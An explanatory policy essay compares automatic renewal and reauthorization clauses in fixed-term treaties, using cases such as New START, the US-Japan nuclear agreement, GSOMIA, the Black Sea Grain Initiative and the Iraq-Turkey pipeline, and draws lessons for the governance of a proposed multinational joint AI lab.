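# Automatic Renewal and Reauthorization in Fixed-Term International Agreements, and the Choice for a Joint AI Lab

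## What happens when an agreement's term runs out

Many international agreements last for a set number of years and need a rule for what happens when the term ends. Drafters usually put this rule in the final clauses, the procedural articles at the end of a treaty that also cover signature, amendment and withdrawal. The two common rules are automatic renewal, under which the agreement continues unless a party gives notice in time to stop it, and reauthorization, under which the agreement ends unless the parties decide to extend it.

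The United States has used both rules in nuclear matters. Its civilian nuclear energy agreement with Japan entered into force in July 1988 for thirty years. Under Article 16, it would "continue in force thereafter" until either government ended it on six months' written notice. The thirty years ran out in July 2018. Neither government had sought a review, The Japan Times (2018) reported, so the agreement stayed in effect.

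New START, which capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, followed the opposite rule. Article XIV of the *New START Treaty*, signed in 2010, set a term of ten years and allowed up to five more if the parties "decide to extend". They extended it once, in 2021, and it expired when the extension ended on February 5, 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) recounts that Russia had offered to keep observing the limits informally, but the United States gave no formal response. Ten months later there were still no negotiations on a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

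The renewal rule explains only part of the difference. Japan and the United States were allies content with their arrangement, while Washington wanted a different treaty from the one it had with Moscow. Still, if New START had contained a clause like Article 16, a government that wanted to be free of the limits in February 2026 would have had to give notice instead of simply letting the treaty expire.

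An agreement's fixed term is the period it is in force before its renewal rule applies, which was thirty years for the US-Japan agreement and ten for New START. The default outcome is what happens if nobody acts or the parties reach no decision by the deadline. By default, an agreement continues under automatic renewal and expires under reauthorization. Automatic renewal is also called "tacit renewal" or an "evergreen clause". A party that wants to stop it must usually act within a notice window, a period before the end of the term.

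The founders of a joint AI lab, a proposed organization that several states would own and govern to develop advanced AI, would face the same choice. If the lab had a fixed term, they would have to decide whether it should carry on or close when its members reach the deadline in deadlock, without enough votes to continue, change or end the arrangement.

### What the law of treaties supplies

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the general rules for how states make, apply and end treaties. Under Article 42, a treaty can end, or a party can leave it, only as the treaty itself or the Convention provides. Article 54 allows either under the treaty's own provisions, or at any time if all the parties consent after consulting the other contracting states.

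Automatic renewal and reauthorization both fall under the first route, and no rule in the Convention favors either one. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the Convention's text, wrote in the commentary to its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) that how and when a treaty ends under its own terms is essentially a question of interpreting and applying those terms. Whether an agreement continues past its term therefore depends mostly on the exact wording of its renewal clause.

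The second route requires all parties to agree because, the Commission reasoned, ending a treaty takes away all the rights of all the parties. They may agree in any form they like. The Commission rejected a theory that only an instrument of the same form or equal weight can end a treaty.

Parties can also agree to lengthen a treaty, because Article 39 of the Convention allows them to amend it. Whatever the renewal clause provides, the parties can together end an agreement early or extend it past its date, so the clause matters mainly when they disagree or when nobody attends to the deadline. It can also make an extension faster. An amendment to New START had to go through the same procedures as the original treaty, including ratification, whereas under the text of Article XIV the parties only had to decide on an extension.

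Some treaties contain no provisions on duration, termination or withdrawal. Under Article 56 of the Convention, a party may not withdraw from such a treaty unless it can establish that the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or unless the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In either case, it must give at least twelve months' notice.

No member of the Commission thought a state could leave a peace or boundary treaty at will, but some wanted to presume a right to leave treaties of alliance on reasonable notice. Others answered that a treaty's nature could not by itself establish the parties' intention, and their view prevailed in the 1966 draft. The exception based on the nature of the treaty appears only in the final Convention.

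Article 56 became an issue in August 1997, when North Korea notified the United Nations that it was withdrawing from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no withdrawal clause. According to *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a United Nations handbook for treaty drafters, the Secretary-General, as custodian of the treaty, replied that the negotiators had left out a withdrawal clause on purpose and that North Korea could not leave unless every other party agreed. Of the fourteen governments that submitted their views, all but Kuwait objected to the withdrawal. States that found an organization and forget to specify how it ends may face a similar problem.

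A treaty with a fixed term falls outside Article 56 because it contains a provision on termination. A party that wants to leave halfway through the term needs a withdrawal clause or the consent of all the others. Without either, it must rely on one of the Convention's special grounds, such as a material breach by another party or a fundamental change of circumstances. A change of circumstances qualifies only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain.

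### Five choices in every renewal rule

When the Commission surveyed treaty practice in 1966, it found that fixed terms usually ran for between one and twelve years, though some ran for twenty, fifty or even ninety-nine. It was more common for a treaty to have a short first period, such as five or ten years, and then continue. These treaties normally continued in one of two ways. Some ran on indefinitely, and a party could leave on six or twelve months' notice. Others renewed for successive periods (rolling terms), and a party had to give notice six months before the current period expired in order to leave.

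If a treaty renews automatically for five-year terms, a government that gives notice of withdrawal a week late can be bound for another five years. If the treaty instead continues indefinitely, the same delay postpones withdrawal by only a week.

Every renewal rule, automatic or not, settles five matters, and the table gives an example of each. All the examples except the US-Japan agreement come from the United Nations handbook. Most are commodity agreements, in which producing and consuming countries run a market scheme through a joint council.

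| Choice | Example | What the rule was |
|---|---|---|
| What silence means | Olive Oil and Table Olives Agreement, 1986 | The agreement ended on December 31, 1991 unless its Council decided to prolong it |
| Who must act | US-Japan nuclear agreement, 1988 | The government that wants to end the agreement must give notice; a government content to continue does nothing |
| How many must agree | International Coffee Agreement, 2000 | A majority of members, holding at least two-thirds of the votes, could extend it |
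| How long the next term lasts | Food Aid Convention, 1999 | Up to two years for each extension |
| Whether renewal can be repeated | International Natural Rubber Agreement, 1987 | Yes, but all extensions together could add no more than two years |

The number of votes needed to extend an agreement matters as much as what happens if members make no decision. Two agreements that both expire by default can differ greatly in how likely they are to expire. The coffee agreement was due to expire on September 30, 2007 unless the Council extended it, and the Council could do so over the objections of members with only a small share of the votes. If an extension had required every member's consent, one government could have ended the agreement by withholding its vote.

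Limits on repeated extensions are easy to overlook at the time of signing. The Coffee Council could grant several extensions, but no more than six years in total. The Russian news agency TASS describes New START's option as a single five-year extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. By February 2026, no further extension was available. Even if both governments had wanted to continue, they would have needed an amendment, a new treaty, or an informal understanding outside the treaty. Russia proposed the last of these.

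The Food Aid Convention did not limit how many times it could be extended. Its members extended it by one year in June 2002 and by two more in June 2003. They could do so only while a related grain trade convention remained in force, and they could review their individual commitments before each extension began. A clause like this lets members renegotiate at every renewal, which helps those whose circumstances have changed but makes contributions less predictable for anyone relying on them.

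### Ending for everyone or leaving alone

In an agreement with more than two parties, one party's notice can lead to either collective termination or individual exit. Collective termination ends the agreement for all parties, and can also result from a missing vote. Individual exit removes only the party that gave notice, and the agreement continues among the rest.

Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* states that withdrawal by either side terminates a bilateral treaty, while withdrawal from a multilateral treaty generally leaves it in force for the other parties. New START and the US-Japan agreement therefore offer limited lessons for a larger group, because in each, one government could end the whole arrangement. A laboratory with eight member states could continue after one withdrew.

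Parties can keep leaving for a long time before the agreement itself is at risk. Under Article 55 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because its membership drops below the number needed for it to enter into force. In the Commission's view, remaining parties that did not want to continue with a smaller group could protect their own interests by agreeing to end the treaty or by leaving one by one.

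If drafters want a treaty to end when too few parties remain, they must say so in the text. The Genocide Convention of 1948 would cease to be in force if withdrawals left it with fewer than sixteen parties, and the Convention on the Political Rights of Women has a similar clause with a threshold of six.

Under a reauthorization rule, termination is collective almost by design. If the required vote fails, the agreement lapses for every member, including those who voted to keep it. With automatic renewal, drafters can let a notice remove only its sender, or let any one notice stop the renewal for all. The second option gives each member as much power to end the agreement as a reauthorization rule that requires unanimity. But the member must use that power openly, by sending a notice, whereas under reauthorization it could simply fail to agree.

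When the parties together terminate an agreement that created an organization, the organization's affairs also have to be wound up. The International Cocoa Agreement of 2001 provided that its Council would continue after termination for as long as it needed to settle the accounts and dispose of the assets. The coffee agreement had a similar provision. When a member withdraws on its own, the organization keeps working, and it remains to be settled what that member owes or takes with it.

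### Renewal is separate from a right to withdraw

A treaty may have a renewal rule that applies at the end of its term, a right to withdraw at any time during the term, both, or neither. New START had both, in neighbouring paragraphs of Article XIV. Each party could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. It had to describe those events in a notice to the other party, and the treaty would end three months after the other party received the notice. Neither government used this right, and the treaty ended under its renewal rule, which did not require either of them to give a reason.

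Most withdrawal clauses require less than New START's did. Helfer reports that the large majority do not require a state to justify its decision, and that the most common condition is six or twelve months' notice. The political scientists Koremenos and Nau examined a random sample of 142 treaties in 2010 and found that 60 percent had an exit clause. Most of the sample was bilateral, and Helfer suspects that exit clauses are more common in multilateral agreements.

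Helfer compares withdrawal clauses to insurance, because a state that knows it can leave is more willing to join and to accept deeper commitments. But a member can later threaten to quit whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who fear this invest less in the common project. A fixed term offers some of the same protection as a withdrawal clause, since every member knows when its obligations may end. It therefore makes sense to settle the length of the term and the right to withdraw together. Members who can leave on a year's notice have less reason to worry about a long term or a renewal without their consent.

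In some agreements the two devices merge after the first term. The US-Japan agreement gave neither government a general right to end it on notice during its first thirty years. Since July 2018, either government has been able to end it at any time with six months' notice. The agreement has no further term or deadline, so its renewal clause now works as a standing right to leave.

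## How automatic renewal works and where it fails

An investment treaty between Angola and Russia has a typical automatic renewal clause. It is a bilateral investment treaty, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. The treaty entered into force on January 12, 2011 for ten years. It then renews for successive five-year terms unless one government notifies the other in writing, at least twelve months before the current term expires, that it intends to end the treaty. If both governments stay silent, the clause produces these dates:

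| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 12, 2011 | The first term of ten years begins |
| January 12, 2020 | Last day for a notice that would end the treaty in 2021 |
| January 12, 2021 | The first five-year renewal begins |
| January 12, 2025 | Last day for a notice that would end the treaty in 2026 |
| January 12, 2026 | The second five-year renewal begins |
| January 12, 2030 | Last day for a notice that would end the treaty in 2031 |

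To stop a renewal, a government must decide a full year in advance. If neither government gave notice by January 12, 2020, a year before the first term ended, the treaty was certain to continue until 2026. A government that took office in mid-2020 and disliked the treaty could have stopped the renewal only with the other side's consent.

This treaty sets a deadline for giving notice but no earliest date, so Angola could write in 2027 to prevent the 2031 renewal. A government that knows it wants to leave can avoid missing the deadline by sending notice years ahead, though its partner will then learn of its plans early.

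### A notice that arrives one day late

Suppose Angola had wanted to leave at the end of the first term, and its notice had reached Moscow on January 13, 2020. The treaty would still have renewed a year later and bound Angola until January 2026, even if Angola had sent the notice on January 12. Under Article 78 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a notice counts from the day the other state receives it, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

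Russia could have accepted the late notice, but it would have had no duty to and could have asked for something in return. The notice might still have counted toward the next expiry date, since it would have arrived well over twelve months before January 2026. A careful government would send a second notice to remove any doubt.

The effect of a late notice depends on what follows the first term. Bangladesh's investment treaties alone contain four different rules. The table shows how each would apply to a treaty with the dates of the Angola-Russia agreement and a twelve-month notice period, if notice arrived on January 13, 2020.

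| After the first ten years, the treaty continues | Bangladesh's treaty with | The late notice ends the treaty on |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely, and either party can give notice at any time | Japan | January 13, 2021 |
| For rolling terms of two years | Switzerland | January 12, 2023 |
| For rolling terms of five years | Italy | January 12, 2026 |
| For rolling terms of ten years, equal to the first | Indonesia | January 12, 2031 |

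Some treaties have even longer terms. Cambodia and Croatia agreed on fifteen years followed by further periods of fifteen, so a government that misses one deadline must wait fifteen years for the next, which may fall to a new generation of ministers.

Rolling terms also appear outside investment law, including in some of the US nuclear cooperation agreements known as 123 agreements. Each rolling term guarantees a period in which neither side can leave on ordinary notice. After its first term, a treaty that continues indefinitely guarantees only the notice period.

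Drafters can combine renewal for fixed terms with the indefinite rule. The treaty between Iceland and Mexico renews for further fixed terms, but either party can end it at any time after the first term, so the length of the later terms hardly matters. The treaty between Bangladesh and South Korea has a more precise version of the indefinite rule. A party may give its twelve months' notice once nine years have passed, so the treaty can end exactly at the end of its first ten years.

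Other clauses are less clear. The treaty between Bangladesh and Uzbekistan provides for automatic extension by "the further period of five years", which could mean one extension or repeated extensions. The ambiguity would not matter until the first extension ran out, and by then the negotiators would probably have moved on to other work.

An agreement among several states must also settle who can stop the renewal. The Commonwealth's *Final Provisions*, a chapter in a guide for treaty drafters, describes an unusual rule in the 2007 investment agreement of COMESA, a common market in eastern and southern Africa. After ten years the agreement continues for another ten unless the member states agree by consensus to end it. A member can withdraw on notice and remains bound for a further twelve months. Its withdrawal does not stop the renewal for the others. A single member can therefore keep the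 agreement in force even if all the others want to end it, although they can each withdraw.

### What happened to the investment treaties

Bilateral investment treaties are the largest group of agreements with clauses of this kind. There were more than 2,860 of them in June 2013, when the United Nations trade and development body, UNCTAD, studied how they end in *International Investment Policymaking in Transition*. The study found that most had a first term of ten or fifteen years and that about 80 percent then continued indefinitely, with a right to terminate at any time. Most of the others renewed for fixed terms, usually as long as the first, and usually had a notice period of six or twelve months.

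UNCTAD estimated that by the end of 2013 there would be more than 1,300 treaties that a party could end or seek to renegotiate at any time. At least 350 more treaties of both types would complete their first term between 2014 and 2018, 103 of them in 2014 alone. UNCTAD added each year's new cases to the total and projected that nearly 1,600 treaties would be open to termination at any time by the end of 2018. For these figures, UNCTAD examined the treaties whose texts it could obtain and extrapolated the rest from a sample of more than 300.

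After the first term of most investment treaties, then, governments no longer risk being bound for another decade because they missed a deadline. Yet few had used their freedom to leave. UNCTAD listed twelve terminated treaties as examples, a very small number beside 1,300, though the list was not meant to be complete. Ecuador had ended nine of them in 2008, and Venezuela, Bolivia and South Africa had ended one each.

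### Does silence keep outdated terms alive?

Critics of automatic renewal can point out that states concluded many of these treaties in the 1990s, before a rise in investor claims against governments made negotiators more cautious. Newer treaties reflect that caution, but the old ones continue on their original terms because nobody has acted to end them. UNCTAD treated the expiry dates as an opportunity to correct inconsistencies and update the treaties.

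Defenders reply that people made plans based on the old terms. An investor who builds a power station in the eighth year of a ten-year treaty wants to know whether the protection will last. The Commonwealth guide notes that a fixed term gives investors less certainty as its end approaches. Governments also benefit from continuity, because a long commitment is a stronger signal to the investors they hope to attract.

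Both arguments are weaker for treaties that either party can end at any time. Old terms survive in these treaties even though each government is free to leave, and investors are guaranteed only the notice period and any protection that outlasts the treaty, typically ten or fifteen years for existing investments. Still, leaving requires sending a notice, which investors may read as a warning. If neither government sends one, both may be satisfied, one may fear the reaction, or no official may have looked at the treaty for years.

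South Africa's experience suggests that a rigid deadline can sometimes make a government pay attention to its treaties. In September 2012 it told Belgium and Luxembourg, which had signed jointly, that it would not renew an investment treaty due to expire in March 2013. It also announced that it intended to end its treaties with other European partners. Most of those treaties were approaching their notice windows and would have continued for ten years or more if South Africa had let the windows pass. A treaty that a party can end at any time never forces such a decision, because the party can always postpone it.

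A government can also update a treaty without ending it, if the other party consents. After joining the European Union in 2004, the Czech Republic amended 21 investment treaties to comply with EU law. UNCTAD notes that a government may give notice of termination to try to bring a reluctant partner back to negotiations, so the notice window can be useful even to a government that would prefer to keep the agreement in some form.

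### South Korea suspends its notice

In November 2016, South Korea and Japan signed the General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA), a pact to protect the military secrets they share. Article 21 of the *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the Government of the Republic of Korea*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, set a one-year term that extends automatically each year unless either party gives written notice ninety days in advance. The short term was unusual because South Korea's other military information agreements run for five years or have no stated period, as Yang notes in *Korea-Japan Summit... Tense Anticipation Over GSOMIA Normalization*.

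The pact renewed without incident in 2017 and 2018. Then a dispute over Koreans whom Japan had forced to work during its colonial rule spread to trade. Japan tightened controls on exports of chipmaking materials, and in August 2019 each country removed the other from its list of preferred trading partners. Later that month South Korea announced that it would not renew GSOMIA, and it sent notice on August 23, just before the deadline.

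On the day of the announcement, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, warned in *The Meaning of GSOMIA Termination* (2019) that domestic opposition, particularly in South Korea, would make the pact hard to restore once it had ended. The notice period left three months to prevent the termination. The United States, an ally of both countries, pressed South Korea to stay in the pact. On November 22, hours before the pact would have expired, South Korea announced that it was suspending the effect of its notice and informed Japan in writing, Arab News Japan reported. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) called this a difficult decision for President Moon Jae-in, whom critics at home accused of giving in to American pressure.

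Article 21 has no procedure for suspending a notice. The general law of treaties allows a state to revoke one before it takes effect, but South Korea had not done so. Seoul gave no new notice before the next deadline, in August 2020. It still maintained that it could end the pact "at any time", according to Asia Business Daily's *Drifting GSOMIA*, while Japan stressed the need for stability. If South Korea was right, it had turned a pact that a party could end only once a year, on ninety days' notice, into one that it could end immediately. The text gives little support for this reading, but neither government tested it.

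The uncertainty lasted more than three years. In March 2023 a new South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared GSOMIA fully normalized after a summit with Japan, and the government withdrew its earlier notices. According to Asia Business Daily's *Complete Normalization of 'Korea-Japan GSOMIA'*, the two countries' trade authorities had announced just before the summit that the export controls would be lifted.

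Automatic renewal helped the pact survive, though diplomacy mattered more. In 2020 the South Korean government could let the pact continue by saying nothing. Kathryn Botto, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told Matsuo that a positive statement in favor of renewal would have attracted more political attention. A reauthorization rule would have required the government to explicitly approve renewal every year, when the public was deeply critical of Japan.

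The length of the term mattered at least as much as the default. If GSOMIA had run for five years, like some of South Korea's other agreements, a notice sent in August 2019 would not have taken effect until November 2021. Because its term was only one year, a trade dispute that began in the summer could threaten the pact by autumn.

### Sixty days or 120 in the Black Sea

The Black Sea Grain Initiative had a much shorter term because two of its parties, Russia and Ukraine, were at war. They set it up with Turkey and the United Nations in July 2022 so that ships could carry grain out of Ukrainian ports that Russia's invasion had closed. It was to last 120 days and could then extend automatically "for the same period" unless a party gave notice that it intended to terminate or modify it.

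The first extension, in November 2022, was for 120 days. As the second approached in March 2023, Russia announced that it would accept only 60. Ukraine answered that the text provided for 120. On March 18 the United Nations and Turkey confirmed that the initiative would continue but did not say for how long. Ukraine's infrastructure minister said the extension was for 120 days, while Russia's foreign ministry insisted on 60.

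Each side could find support in the clause. Ukraine relied on the words "for the same period". Russia could present its demand as a notice of intent to modify, which the clause expressly allowed as a way to prevent automatic extension. But the clause had no rule for what happened after such a notice. The initiative might have continued on the old terms during talks, continued on the terms Russia wanted, or ended. The clause also had no minimum notice period, so a party could raise the matter days before the deadline.

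Russia's reading prevailed in practice because ships could not use the corridor safely without Russian cooperation. In May 2023, as the sixty days ran out, the parties agreed on two more months. Russia withdrew on July 17 and the initiative ended, about when the March extension would have expired under Ukraine's reading. The shorter period had given Russia an extra deadline in May at which to press its demands over its own food and fertilizer exports.

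A clearer clause would have prevented the argument over dates. It could have extended the initiative for 120 days on its existing terms unless all parties accepted a change. Russia could still have replied with a notice of termination, and perhaps would have, since the others needed its cooperation.

### Turkey ends the pipeline agreement

Iraq exports oil from its northern fields through a pipeline to the Turkish port of Ceyhan, under an agreement the two governments signed in 1973. A 2010 amendment gave the arrangement a fifteen-year term from July 2011. Ahmed Mousa Jiyad, a consultant and former economist at Iraq's oil ministry who holds copies of the documents, writes in *Turkey Ends ITPA* that either party could propose an amendment or a new agreement two years before the term ended. Otherwise the arrangement could end or extend automatically for five years, and a party that wanted to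 end it had to give written notice one year ahead.

The clause set aside a year for proposals, from July 2024 to the deadline for notice in July 2025, and left another year before the term ended in July 2026. If both governments had stayed silent, the arrangement would have continued until July 2031.

Turkey had reason to want something different, because an arbitration tribunal had ordered it in March 2023 to pay Iraq a net sum of about $1.5 billion. Iraq had brought the case after oil from its autonomous Kurdistan region was exported through Ceyhan without Baghdad's approval. On July 21, 2025, six days before the notice deadline, Turkey published a presidential decree ending the agreement effective July 27, 2026.

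Iraq's oil ministry played down the decree. In *Iraq: Pipeline Termination a Formality*, Aziz quoted a ministry source as saying that the two sides had been negotiating since July 2024 and that Turkey had sent a draft of a broader agreement on oil, gas, petrochemicals and electricity. Jiyad accepted that the notice complied with the clause, but argued that Turkey should have made its proposals in July 2024 instead of giving notice first. He also blamed the Iraqi government for doing too little to develop other export routes, even though it had known since the amendment that the arrangement might end in 2026.

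In July 2025, S&P Global interpreted the year of notice as time for Iraq and Turkey to negotiate a new agreement. By June 2026 they still had not reached one, and Iraq asked for at least one more year on the existing terms, as IENE's *Iraq Has Asked Turkey to Extend the Kirkuk-Ceyhan Oil Pipeline Deal* (2026) reported. A Turkish official quoted by Pipeline Technology Journal (2026) saw no point in extending an agreement that had led to arbitration.

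The agreement expired on July 27, 2026. Iraq's prime minister, Ali al-Zaidi, visited Ankara the next day, and many expected the two governments to sign a renewal. They signed five accords on subjects such as education and transport, but none on the pipeline, according to Amwaj Media's *Why Turkiye let the Kirkuk-Ceyhan Pipeline Deal Expire* (2026). The energy newsletter MEES estimated that up to 220,000 barrels a day of Iraqi exports were at risk. Its sources said the two sides disagreed over whose oil could use the line. Iraq was willing to carry Turkish and possibly Syrian oil in the Turkish section, but feared that outside supplies might also enter the pipeline in Kurdistan.

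On August 1, Turkey's state pipeline company and two Iraqi state oil companies signed a one-year contract while their governments continued to negotiate a long-term agreement, Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye, Iraq sign one-year oil pipeline deal* reported. The contract covers 750,000 barrels a day. Turkey's energy minister described this figure as capacity, but MEES reported it as a minimum for exports, which had averaged 181,000 barrels a day in July.

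The gap without an agreement lasted only days, but an earlier one was longer. The previous accord expired in March 2010, and the governments were not ready to sign its renewal until that September, according to Energia.gr's *Iraq to sign oil pipeline accord with Turkey Sunday*. The pipeline was then carrying about a quarter of Iraq's crude exports. Partners who both profit from a shared installation have strong reasons to keep it running when the legal basis lapses, but the side that can better withstand a stoppage has the advantage in the talks that follow. In 2026 the pipeline was Iraq's main route to market, while Turkey had grown used to doing without the oil during years of interruption.

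Iraq wanted the agreement to continue, and the text provided for an automatic five-year extension, but a single decree removed it. Iraq got one year under a contract between companies instead of five more years under a treaty. The founders of a joint AI lab would have to expect similar pressure from any member that hosted most of the computers, because that member could give notice and then negotiate over access to them.

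The clause did give Iraq a year's warning. Under a reauthorization rule, Turkey could have kept negotiating until July 2026 and then declined to sign.

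## How arms control treaties are extended by decision

The United States and Russia extended New START in 2021, two days before it was due to expire. It then expired in 2026. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. It also required inspections and regular data exchanges so that each side could check the other's figures.

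Under Article XIV of New START, the strategic arms treaty between the United States and Russia, the two countries had to consider an extension jointly if either raised it. They could extend the treaty by no more than five years, and a later arms reduction treaty could replace it sooner.

The duty to consider an extension was weak. A government could fulfil it by attending a meeting and refusing, and the article set no date by which talks had to begin. The parties could also bargain over the length of an extension, up to five years. It was unclear whether they could divide the five years into several shorter extensions, but they never had to settle this because they took all five at once.

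### The failed talks of 2020

The treaty had entered into force on February 5, 2011, so its first term ended on February 5, 2021. The Obama administration briefly considered an extension before it left office but did not raise the idea with Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), a study for US lawmakers. The first Trump administration spent 2018 and 2019 reviewing the treaty. Its officials complained that the treaty would not count new long-range weapons Russia was developing, did not cover Russia's many shorter-range nuclear weapons, and did not include China.

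Russia also had conditions. In March 2019, its ambassador in Washington said Moscow would not discuss an extension until the United States addressed Russia's complaint about how it had converted American submarine launch tubes and bombers to remove them from the treaty's count. By December, President Putin had dropped this condition and offered to extend the treaty immediately.

Serious talks began only in June 2020, in Vienna. Marshall Billingslea, the American envoy, invited China, which did not come. In August he stopped insisting that China join at once and instead asked Russia to sign a political framework for a future treaty covering all nuclear warheads, with stronger verification. In September he warned that the United States would demand more for an extension if Russia refused, and would put more warheads on its missiles if the treaty lapsed. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign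 minister, answered that Moscow would not accept the American terms even in return for a full five-year extension.

The two governments came closest to agreement in October. American officials said the two sides had agreed in principle to pair a short extension, probably of one or two years, with a freeze on all warheads for the same period. Russia denied there was a deal. On October 16 Putin proposed extending the treaty for at least a year without conditions, and the White House rejected the proposal. Four days later Russia's foreign ministry said Russia would accept a one-year freeze if the United States added no other demands. The United States replied that it was ready to meet immediately to complete a verifiable agreement.

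Moscow regarded verification as an added condition. The United States wanted a detailed definition of a warhead, a declaration of each side's stockpile, and a plan to verify the freeze (Reif and Bugos, 2021, *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*). The talks were still deadlocked over these demands when Trump left office.

By then both governments were willing to extend the treaty for at least a year, but they disagreed about what should come with the extension. Because the treaty could not continue without both signatures, either could hold out for its own terms.

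### The extension of 2021

Joe Biden became president sixteen days before the treaty was due to expire. The steps that followed took less than two weeks.

| Date in 2021 | Step |
|---|---|
| January 21 | The Biden administration announces that it will seek the full five years |
| January 26 | Biden and Putin speak; the US embassy in Moscow proposes the extension in a diplomatic note and the Russian foreign ministry accepts; the Kremlin sends a bill to parliament |
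| January 27 | Both chambers of the Russian parliament approve the bill |
| January 29 | Putin signs it into law |
| February 3 | The governments exchange further notes and the extension takes effect |
| February 5 | The treaty would otherwise have expired |

The two governments exchanged notes twice, first to agree on the extension and then to confirm that they had completed the internal procedures legally needed to carry it out. The State Department's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2021) reproduces the first exchange, in which the embassy proposed a new expiry date of February 5, 2026. The embassy's note and the Russian reply would together form an agreement that would take effect only after the second exchange.

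The United States and Russia followed different procedures to extend New START. The US Senate had approved the treaty in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, and the text already contained the option to extend. The Congressional Research Service explains that Biden could therefore use the option without asking the Senate again. Russian law required parliament to consent to Putin's decision. Russian officials had warned that this might take weeks or months, but each chamber approved it in less than a day.

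A more independent parliament might have missed the deadline, and the treaty would then have lapsed even though both presidents wanted to keep it. The risk grows with the number of members. If eight states had to reauthorize a joint AI lab, a delay in any one state's domestic procedure could end it.

Timing also helped the extension. If New START had entered into force a month earlier, in January 2011, its original term would have ended while Trump was still president and the talks were deadlocked.

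Critics in Washington thought a five-year extension was too long, and some of Biden's advisers had reportedly favored a shorter one. Jim Risch, a senior Republican senator, said that Putin now had "no incentive to negotiate" and would decline further discussions. The administration argued that the extension allowed time for talks on a wider agreement.

Risch was wrong about the first year, because Biden and Putin agreed in June 2021 to start a dialogue on strategic stability, and their delegations met in July, in September and again in January 2022. But Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month, and the two countries have not negotiated a successor since. A shorter extension would hardly have helped. A one-year extension would have expired on February 5, 2022, less than three weeks before the invasion, and a two-year extension would have expired in February 2023,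 the month Russia suspended the treaty.

### Suspension, an informal offer and expiry

The two sides had stopped inspections in early 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. On February 21, 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Putin's conditions for returning were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that arms control talks include France and Britain. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and information from missile tests, and the United States responded in kind. Article XIV provided for withdrawal but did not mention suspension.

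Russia still appears to have kept roughly to the numerical limits. The State Department found no large-scale activity above them after the suspension, though it thought Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. For its last three years, New START consisted mainly of limits that each side monitored with its own satellites and other intelligence.

On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States "acts in a similar spirit" and avoids steps that might upset the balance of deterrence (Liang, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, 2025). The offer included no verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea but sent no formal reply. In January 2026 he told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires" (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026).

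American experts disagreed about the offer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026). Supporters said that another year of limits would give Washington time to decide how to respond to China's nuclear buildup without also worrying about new Russian deployments. They added that the United States could plan for a larger force in the meantime, and some thought Russia could expand faster if the limits ended. Opponents answered that the United States needed to start adding warheads to deter Russia and China together, and that an offer without verification might not be sincere. Some also feared that one renewal would create an expectation of more, which would narrow American choices later.

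This last objection applies to reauthorization generally. A government may refuse even a short extension it would otherwise accept, because it expects pressure to grant the next one.

In late talks in Abu Dhabi, negotiators reportedly discussed observing New START's limits informally for six months. Liang notes that the Kremlin confirmed these discussions but American officials did not. The treaty expired on February 5. Sasipornkarn (2026) reports in *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START* that hours later Trump called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a new, modernized one. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had said the day before that real arms control now had to include China, which refuses to take part.

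Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament the following week that Moscow would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. But this informal restraint does not replace the lapsed treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's monitoring satellites, or its commission for handling disputes. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026). In November the US ambassador to NATO said that a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti, 2026).

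### How much the renewal rule mattered

The renewal rule's one definite effect in 2026 was to rule out a second extension. In 2021 the governments had needed thirteen days to extend a binding treaty, because its text gave them that option. Five years later they no longer had it, and could arrange only an informal promise in the time available. RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026) cites an American official who said that any continued compliance would have to rest on a "handshake".

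The rule also made the Russian offer less attractive. A formal extension would have kept the inspection and data duties legally in force, even if Russia kept refusing to carry them out. An informal promise to respect the limits would not have done so, and American opponents of the offer could object that the United States had no way to check compliance.

Politics probably mattered more. Putin proposed a one-year commitment that was not legally binding and that either side could abandon, which was less than an extension would have required. The United States still did not accept it, and a government unwilling to make that commitment would probably not have agreed to five more binding years. Russia had also made its return to inspections conditional on American policy in Ukraine, so a second extension would not by itself have restored them.

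The parties to START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, could extend it by agreement for five years at a time, as often as they liked. They never did, and it expired on December 5, 2009, after fifteen years in force.

By then both governments wanted verification to be simpler and cheaper than it had been under START I, as New START's preamble records. They were already negotiating New START when START I expired, signed it in April 2010 and brought it into force in February 2011. A much simpler treaty, signed in 2002, remained in force in the meantime, but there were no START inspections for fourteen months.

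Such a gap does harm even when both sides expect it to close. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told CFR's *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) that without inspections, intelligence agencies give wider ranges for the size of the other side's forces. Commanders who see wider ranges, he said, tend to ask for more weapons.

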